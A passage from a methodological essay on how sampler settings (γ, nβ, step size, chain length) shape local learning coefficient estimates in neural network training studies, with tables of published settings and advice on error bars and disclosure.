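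Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on five training runs of each model. The regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model always showed the first four stages, but in three of the five runs its last stage split into two. This is good evidence that the stages are not accidents of one training run, but it does not test the sampler settings, because a distortion caused by γ would probably appear in all five runs.

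#### Where the rises and falls come from

Their published figures allow a further check. An LLC estimate is nβ times the gap between the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's own loss, so the changes in the estimate and the checkpoint's loss over a stage give the change in the sampled loss. The table uses nβ = 21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model. The revised paper lists the 66.7 directly, along with γ = 13.3, which is well below the 67 implied by an entry in the earlier version. The calculation is approximate because it uses the test loss as the baseline.

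| Stage | Change in checkpoint loss | Change in LLC estimate | Implied change in sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language: word-fragment pairs | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| Language: common longer sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| Language: first part of the pattern-copying circuit | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
| Language: rest of the circuit | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 |
| Language: no identified change | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 |
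| Regression: best guess without context | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| Regression: learning from context | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| Regression: specialising to typical inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| Regression: further specialising | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| Regression: no identified change | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

In the regression model's first two stages, the checkpoint's loss fell by 2.5 while the sampled loss hardly changed, because the sampler moved the weights far enough to undo the whole improvement. The estimate therefore rose by nβ times the fall in loss, so the overall rise across these stages adds nothing to the loss curve. The estimate should still rise at any settings where the sampler undoes the improvement, but the size of the rise would grow with nβ and would not settle at a fixed exponent.

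Over the next two stages, the checkpoint's loss fell by only 0.12 but the sampled loss fell by almost 1, so the network became much less sensitive to the sampler's perturbations. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many weights in the network's normalisation layers went to zero, which left its output insensitive to many other parameters. The resulting fall in the estimated coefficient is not visible in the loss curve, and it is the part of the coefficient's curve that most needs testing at other values of γ and nβ.

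Some of the other changes are small. In the language model, the estimate falls by 1.57 while the first part of the circuit forms, because the sampled loss falls by 0.25 and the checkpoint's loss falls by only 0.18. A modest change in how far the sampler moves could turn that fall in the estimate into a rise. In the regression model, the final rise of 3.56 is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.2 that Hoogland and colleagues report across sampling seeds.

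Their comparison with the Hessian shows that the regression model's curvature and LLC estimate sometimes moved in opposite directions. From about step 20,000, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues fell while the LLC estimate was still rising. Curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, but the LLC estimate kept falling after step 126,000. The estimate therefore does not just follow total curvature. The opposite movements also mean that the network may be in the same situation as A and B, where the order depends on the cutoff.

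*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), by George Wang and colleagues, also relies on shape, but it compares curves for different parts of one network. They estimate a refined LLC for individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves are similar at first and then diverge, with patterns that differ between types of head. The cutoff can affect this comparison too. If one head becomes steep in a few directions and another becomes gently curved in many, their curves will separate at most cutoffs, but which curve ends up higher depends on the settings.

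### One classifier at four localization scales

Cai varied the localization directly, on the five digit classifiers whose early estimates were strongly negative. The localization radius was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times the root-mean-square size of the network's weights. Cai ran all four radii at epochs 1, 40 and 100. The table gives the change from epoch 40 to epoch 100, with the standard deviation across the five networks in brackets:

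| Relative radius | Ordinary estimate | Variance-based, uncorrected | Variance-based, corrected for noise | Corrected, after removing the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +47.5 (10.5) | −345.9 (11.8) | +5.5 (2.5) | −45 (45) |
| 1 | +120.7 (12.7) | −242.2 (9.9) | +48.3 (8.5) | −65 (119) |
| 2 | +261.1 (15.6) | −8.3 (39.0) | +101.1 (33.2) | −818 (876) |
| 4 | +417.0 (22.6) | +76.1 (71.8) | +53.4 (73.8) | −8,999 (8,404) |

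The ordinary estimate, which uses the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline, rises in all 20 combinations of network and radius. The size of the rise grows almost ninefold over an eightfold change in radius. This is the pattern we would expect if the common defence is correct.

Whether the estimate rises or falls late in training depends on the baseline. At a relative radius of 1, the late rise becomes a fall in every network when the baseline is the lowest loss on the chain's path, taken from either the same checkpoint or the final one. Between epochs 40 and 100, the sampled loss fell by 0.041 and the checkpoint's own loss, which is the ordinary baseline, fell by 0.053, so the ordinary estimate rises only because its baseline fell more. The checkpoint's own loss is the right baseline at a minimum, but a baseline from the final checkpoint adds the progress of later training to every earlier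 estimate. At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, however, a rise in the ordinary estimate may show only that training lowered the loss faster at the checkpoint than around it.

After correction for mini-batch noise, the variance-based estimate falls from epoch 1 to epoch 40 in all 20 combinations, then rises in 19 of them. The evidence for the rise is weakest at the largest radius, where the average rise of 53 has a standard error of 33 across the five networks and is compatible with no change. Without the noise correction, the change after epoch 40 goes from strongly negative to slightly positive as the radius grows, so its direction depends on γ.

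When Cai subtracts the part of each loss that the checkpoint's gradient predicts, the late rise remains in only 3 of the 20 combinations. But the subtraction is not a clean correction, because the slope interacts strongly with what remains. At a relative radius of 1, the total change of +48.3 is the sum of −64.8 from what remains after the subtraction, −166.6 from the slope and +279.7 from their interaction. The rise therefore can't be credited to either curvature or slope alone.

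These comparisons don't show whether the settings change when the trough occurs, because three epochs are too few to locate it. At a relative radius of 1, where Cai measured every epoch, the five networks reached their lowest values between epochs 37 and 49. The trough is broad, with the average staying between 175 and 182 from epoch 35 to epoch 50, so a small change in settings could move its lowest point by ten epochs. Nobody has checked whether it does.

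### Fixed settings or settings tuned to each checkpoint

Settings that suit a trained network may fail early in training. Tuning the step size at each checkpoint is fine as long as every chain converges. But if nβ or γ varies between checkpoints, the curve mixes changes in the network with changes in the quantity being estimated.

When chains do not converge, the estimate depends partly on how far they can travel. In flat directions, that distance grows with √(εT), where ε is the step size and T is the number of steps. A researcher who halves the step size at a steep checkpoint should therefore double the number of steps there to keep that distance the same.

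RMSProp-SGLD's effective step size can change during training even when the settings stay fixed, because the sampler divides each parameter's step size by the typical size of its gradient. If gradients shrink tenfold over training, the effective step size grows tenfold, and a chain that hasn't settled travels about three times as far in flat directions at the end of training as at the beginning. This alone can make a curve rise. A γ strong enough for the chain to settle in every direction prevents this.

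Cai's radius differs in that it varies by a rule fixed in advance. It grows with the size of the weights, so γ falls as the weights grow. One argument for such a rule comes from normalisation layers, which Hitchcock and Hoogland list among the sources of symmetry in neural networks. If a layer's output feeds directly into a normalisation step, doubling all the layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvatures by four. With γ fixed, a direction at the cutoff would then add 0.10 to the estimate instead of 0.25, so the curve would fall even though the function had not changed. A radius that doubles with the weights also divides γ by four, which removes this artefact.

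For weights without that symmetry, the same rule can create a false rise. Cai's corrected variance-based estimate rose 27% between epochs 40 and 100, and doubling the relative radius from 1 to 2 at epoch 40 multiplied it by 2.6. If the estimate grows with the radius at that rate, an increase of about 19% in the typical size of the weights would produce the whole rise. Cai's program records the radius at every checkpoint, so it would be easy to check how much the weights grew. Computing the curve both with γ fixed and with the radius tied to the weights is a good precaution in any network with normalisation layers.

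### A test for shape stability

A direct test is to recompute the curve at several settings and check whether the claimed feature is still there. Before running it, the researcher writes down the claim and fixes the procedure for finding turning points, including the smoothing and the tolerance. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the smoothing until the turning points agree across settings.

Five versions of the curve are a reasonable minimum: the original settings, γ four times higher, γ four times lower, half the step size with twice as many steps, and the original settings with a new random seed. The last two should leave the curve unchanged apart from noise. The new seed matters because sharing one seed across the curve can smooth it and make it look more certain than it is.

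The natural measure of order is the share of checkpoint pairs that keep their order between two versions of the curve. This is Hitchcock and Hoogland's rate applied to one training run. It needs to focus on the period in question, because most pairs compare checkpoints far apart in training. With 25 checkpoints there are 300 pairs, so if the claimed feature is a small dip between two neighbouring checkpoints, a version without the dip still keeps 299 pairs in order and scores 99.7%.

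The timing test finds the turning point in each version of the curve and measures how far it has moved from the original within the same training run. Checkpoints must be close together around the turning point, because a shift smaller than the gap between them can't be detected. It also helps to report the width of the peak or trough, which is the range of steps over which the curve stays within its noise of the extreme value.

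Each training run counts as one independent observation. Running more chains at one checkpoint reduces the sampling noise but doesn't show whether another network would behave the same way. Results from different settings on one network aren't independent of each other either. Cai's 20 positive results for the ordinary estimate come from only five networks. If positive and negative results were equally likely, the chance of all five networks giving positive results would be 1 in 32, compared with about one in a million for 20 independent results. The sizes of the changes are much stronger evidence than their signs, since most are many times their standard error. Cai correctly averages the chains within each network before comparing the five averages.

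The compute required is manageable for small models. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours for the main curve of their two-layer language model, but only about 2 TPU-hours for each additional training run, for which they used fewer chains. At that rate, five training runs in all five versions would take about 60 TPU-hours, including the extra time for the version with doubled chain length.

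If the shape changes with the step size or the seed, the sampler is causing the change, and the curve should be re-estimated with longer chains or smaller steps before anyone interprets it. If the shape changes only with γ, the result may still be informative. When two checkpoints swap order as γ rises, their curvature is probably spread differently between steep and flat directions, as it is for A and B. A turning point that moves steadily with the logarithm of γ suggests that a group of directions is crossing the cutoff during training. A report of either finding should state the range of γ over which it holds.

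## Judging a published estimate: error bars and disclosed settings

Readers of a published LLC curve usually can't rerun it at other settings, so they have to judge it by its error bars and the settings in the appendix. The error bars typically cover only random variation from the sampler or from training, so the settings are often the better guide to whether the estimate is accurate and which other estimates it can be compared with.

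### Error bars from several chains

The simplest error bar comes from running several chains from one checkpoint. If C chains give estimates with standard deviation s, their average has a standard error of s/√C. Running more chains shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. With eight chains, the standard deviation is almost 3 times the standard error, so an error bar is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it shows.

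Error bars show whether another run of the sampler would give a similar number. They can't detect an error that every chain makes. In the three-direction quadratic example, chains with a step size of 0.001 all give about 2.60, although a perfect sampler would return 1.10. Adding chains only narrows the bar around 2.60. Error bars also miss flat directions that no chain runs long enough to explore, as well as any error in the baseline loss, which all chains share. They can't show the effect of β or γ either, because every chain uses the same values.

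For a digit classifier, Lau and colleagues ran four 400-step chains per network and used the spread of the estimates across chains as "a proxy for estimation stability". That wording is accurate because the chains can agree on an estimate that is wrong.

Chains can also share some of their random noise. Ji and colleagues ran two chains per estimate on strings of matched brackets, and gave both chains the same mini-batches in the same order. Mini-batch noise therefore pushes both chains in similar directions, so the spread between them understates that noise. Even with independent noise, two chains are too few for a useful error bar, because a 95% interval from two values extends 12.7 standard errors each way, compared with 3.2 for four values and 2.4 for eight.

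The same study shows how averaging can introduce the same error into both chains. For a single attention head, each chain has a nominal burn-in of 100 steps followed by 60 saved draws, but the reported figure averages all 160 steps. In a direction too flat to settle that quickly, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so including the burn-in lowers that direction's contribution by about 38% in both chains.

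### Correlated draws and the effective sample size

Some error bars come from the draws within a chain instead. This goes wrong if the calculation treats the draws as independent, because each one starts where the last one ended. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

N is the number of draws, and ρₖ is the correlation between losses recorded k steps apart. If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each step, the formula simplifies to N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

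Suppose eight chains keep 1,500 draws each, the correlation ρ between successive draws is 0.98, and nβ times the loss fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10. Each chain is then equivalent to about 15 independent draws, and all eight to about 121. The standard error is 10/√121, or about 0.91. Treating all 12,000 draws as independent would give 0.09, an error bar about ten times too narrow. Keeping only every tenth draw leaves the standard error almost unchanged, because the remaining 1,200 draws are still equivalent to about 121 independent ones.

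Mini-batch losses can hide how slowly the chain moves, because their noise is nearly independent from step to step and so lowers the correlation between neighbouring losses. If the noise has nine times the variance of the real fluctuations in this example, ρ₁ falls from 0.98 to about 0.10. With that value, the simplified formula gives a standard error of 0.32, while the correct one is 0.95. The full sum avoids this mistake because it includes the small correlations that persist for hundreds of steps.

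An easier method is to average each chain and compute the standard error from those averages. If the chains are independent, this accounts for correlation between draws within a chain. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes four to eight chains as typical and notes that the effective sample size matters more than the number of draws.

### Spread over training seeds and over settings

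Readers need estimates from several training runs with different random seeds to judge whether another network would have a similar estimate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained 25 agents to find cheese in a small grid and estimated the LLC in three phases of learning. The averages were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The increase between phases is clear, but a single agent in the second phase could easily have an estimate of 80 or 170.

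Sampler noise also contributes to these standard deviations. If estimates from single chains for one agent had a standard deviation of 60 (an invented figure), the average of the study's five chains would have a standard error of about 27. Removing that contribution would lower the standard deviation between agents in the third phase from 85 to about 81. Readers can make this correction only if a paper reports the spread over chains separately.

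For their ResNet18 image classifier, Lau and colleagues plot 95% intervals over five seeds. Each seed changes the initial weights, the training run and the sampler's noise together. Seaborn, the plotting library they used, computes these intervals by resampling the observed values. With five values, such an interval is about 37% narrower than a standard t-interval and, if the values are normally distributed, contains the true mean only about 85% of the time.

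The error bars that Hitchcock and Hoogland plot for their deep linear networks show how much the relative error varies across networks, measured as a standard deviation. They ran only one chain per network so that they could test more architectures, and the bars don't measure sampler noise separately.

Only a spread over settings, not one over seeds, shows how much a result depends on the chosen scale. In Cai's digit classifiers, the late rise in the ordinary estimate grew almost ninefold across the four localization radii, far more than it varied between networks.

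Reporting results across a range of settings also shows whether the main result is a best case. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* compares its estimates of each training example's influence with the results of retraining without that example. Its main result uses the settings with the highest correlation between the two, but it also plots the correlation across values of β, γ and ε, so readers can compare the chosen settings with nearby ones. The correlation changes smoothly across these values.

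### Settings in published studies

The table converts settings to common units where possible. For the deep linear networks and image classifiers of Lau and colleagues, nβ is calculated from β = 1/log n. "Not stated" means the description of the estimation gives no value. A dash means the table gives no value, though the study may still report one.

| Study and model | Sampler | ε | γ | nβ | Batch size | Chains | Steps per chain (discarded) | Sweep shown |
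|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | SGLD | 0.00000002–0.0000005 | 1 | about 8,700–72,000 | 500 | not stated | 10,000–50,000 (90%) | no |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18, main experiments | SGLD | 0.0000002 | 1 | about 4,600 | 2,048 | not stated | 2,500 or 3,000 (90%) | no |
| Lau and colleagues, digit classifier | SGLD | 0.00001 | 100 | about 5,500 | 512 | 4 | 400 (not stated) | no |
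| Lau and colleagues, language model | SGLD | 0.001 | 100 | β = 0.22, n not stated | not stated | 20 | 200 (not stated) | no |
| Chen and colleagues, 18-parameter network | – | 0.0000005–0.00005 | 0.1 | about 590 | – | 10 | 10,000 (–) | – |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | SGLD | 0.001 | 100 or 200 | about 22 | – | – | 200 (not stated) | – |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | SGLD | 0.0003 | 13 or 67 | about 67 | 1,024 | – | 5,000 (1,000) | yes |
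| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | SGLD | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 30 | 1,024 | 8 | 4,000 (2,500) | yes |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland, deep linear networks | five compared | varied | 1 | about 72,000 | 500 | 1 | 50,000 (45,000) | yes |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* | preconditioned SGLD | 0.000001 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,800 levels | 5 | 6,000 (not stated) | – |
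| Cai, digit classifiers | SGLD | – | varies with weight size | 10,000 | – | 5 | 100,000 (30,000) | yes, over γ |
| Ji and colleagues, one attention head | SGLD | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 1.77 | 8 | 2 | 160 (none) | – |
| Ji and colleagues, full model | SGLD | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 1.77 | 8 | 2 | 210 (none) | – |

### Which estimates can be compared

The values of nβ in the table differ by a factor of about 40,000, so most pairs of studies measure the loss at very different scales. For networks that classify MNIST digits, Lau and colleagues report estimates around 1,000, while Cai reports 373 at the end of training. The difference could come from the networks, nβ or the localization, and a reader can't tell which from the two estimates alone.

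Across papers, the two-layer language models have the most similar settings, with the same step size and chain length. But Lau and colleagues give β = 1/log(100) without the n that multiplies it. Even if nβ is about 22 in both, the cutoff curvature for Hoogland and colleagues' model could be either 4.8 or 9.4, because they give two values of γ. These figures use the rough rule of adding 1/(εT) to γ.

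Two estimates from one paper are comparable when they share the same architecture, loss, sampler and settings, and the chains worked at both checkpoints. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of ResNet18 experiments. When they trained with a penalty on large weights, they left the penalty out of the sampled loss so that the loss function was the same for every network.

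Comparisons between the learning-rate and weight-penalty experiments are less reliable. The learning-rate experiments use ε = 0.0000002 and 3,000 steps, while the weight-penalty experiments use ε = 0.00000005 and 2,000 steps. Although γ is 1 in both, the rough rule gives effective pulls of about 1,700 and 10,000, respectively. Moderately curved directions therefore contribute much less to the estimates in the weight-penalty experiments.

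Ji and colleagues' estimates raise the same issue within a single network. Comparing two attention heads is reasonable because they have the same settings, but a head and the full model have different ones. Accounting for run length, the effective pull is about 250 for the head and 950 for the full model, so a gap between their estimates partly reflects how far each chain could move.

The way the loss is averaged can also change the scale. Ji and colleagues count only errors on closing brackets but divide by the total number of positions. If closing brackets were half as common in a second dataset, the same error per bracket would produce half the loss, which would affect the estimate in the same way as halving nβ.

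*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* avoids this kind of problem when comparing agents trained under different conditions. Its loss is the regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average return. The regret depends on how heavily the environment discounts late rewards and where it places the cheese. The optimal policies are the same across the conditions studied, so the paper proposes estimating every agent's LLC with one fixed regret function.

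Dividing the paper's third-phase average estimate of 329 by its nβ of 1,000 shows that sampling raised the regret by about 0.33. An episode can't return more than 1, so the sampled policies lost a large part of the return an agent can get. The same limit means that no estimate at this nβ can exceed 1,000, however large the network. The paper lists chains that perform no better than a generic policy as a failure to avoid, and publishing that policy's regret beside the loss traces would show how close the chains came to this failure.

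### What a report should disclose

- **The sampler's exact update and its step size.** These reveal steps that are too large for the curvature, and prevent factor-of-two errors when someone copies the settings.
- **nβ, with n and β given separately.** Readers can then work out how far the sampled loss rose, and notice when β appears in place of nβ.
- **γ in the units of the update, and any rule by which it changes.** This reveals differences between checkpoints that come from the localization.
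- **Steps per chain, burn-in, and which draws enter the average.** These expose chains that were too short and averages that include the initial climb.
- **The loss, its data and the source of the baseline.** These show whether two estimates use the same scale, and whether baseline noise could explain a difference.
- **What each error bar measures, with the numbers of chains and training seeds.** This prevents readers from mistaking sampler noise for variation between networks, or correlated draws for independent ones.
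- **Loss traces and the full-dataset gradient at important checkpoints.** Traces reveal drift, spikes and sudden drops, and the gradient reveals a slope that a positive estimate can hide.
- **The number of excluded chains and the reason for excluding them.** This reveals averages that include only the runs that happened to survive.
- **The calibration sweep, the rule for choosing from it, and estimates at a second γ.** These reveal settings chosen for a favourable result, and conclusions that hold at only one scale.
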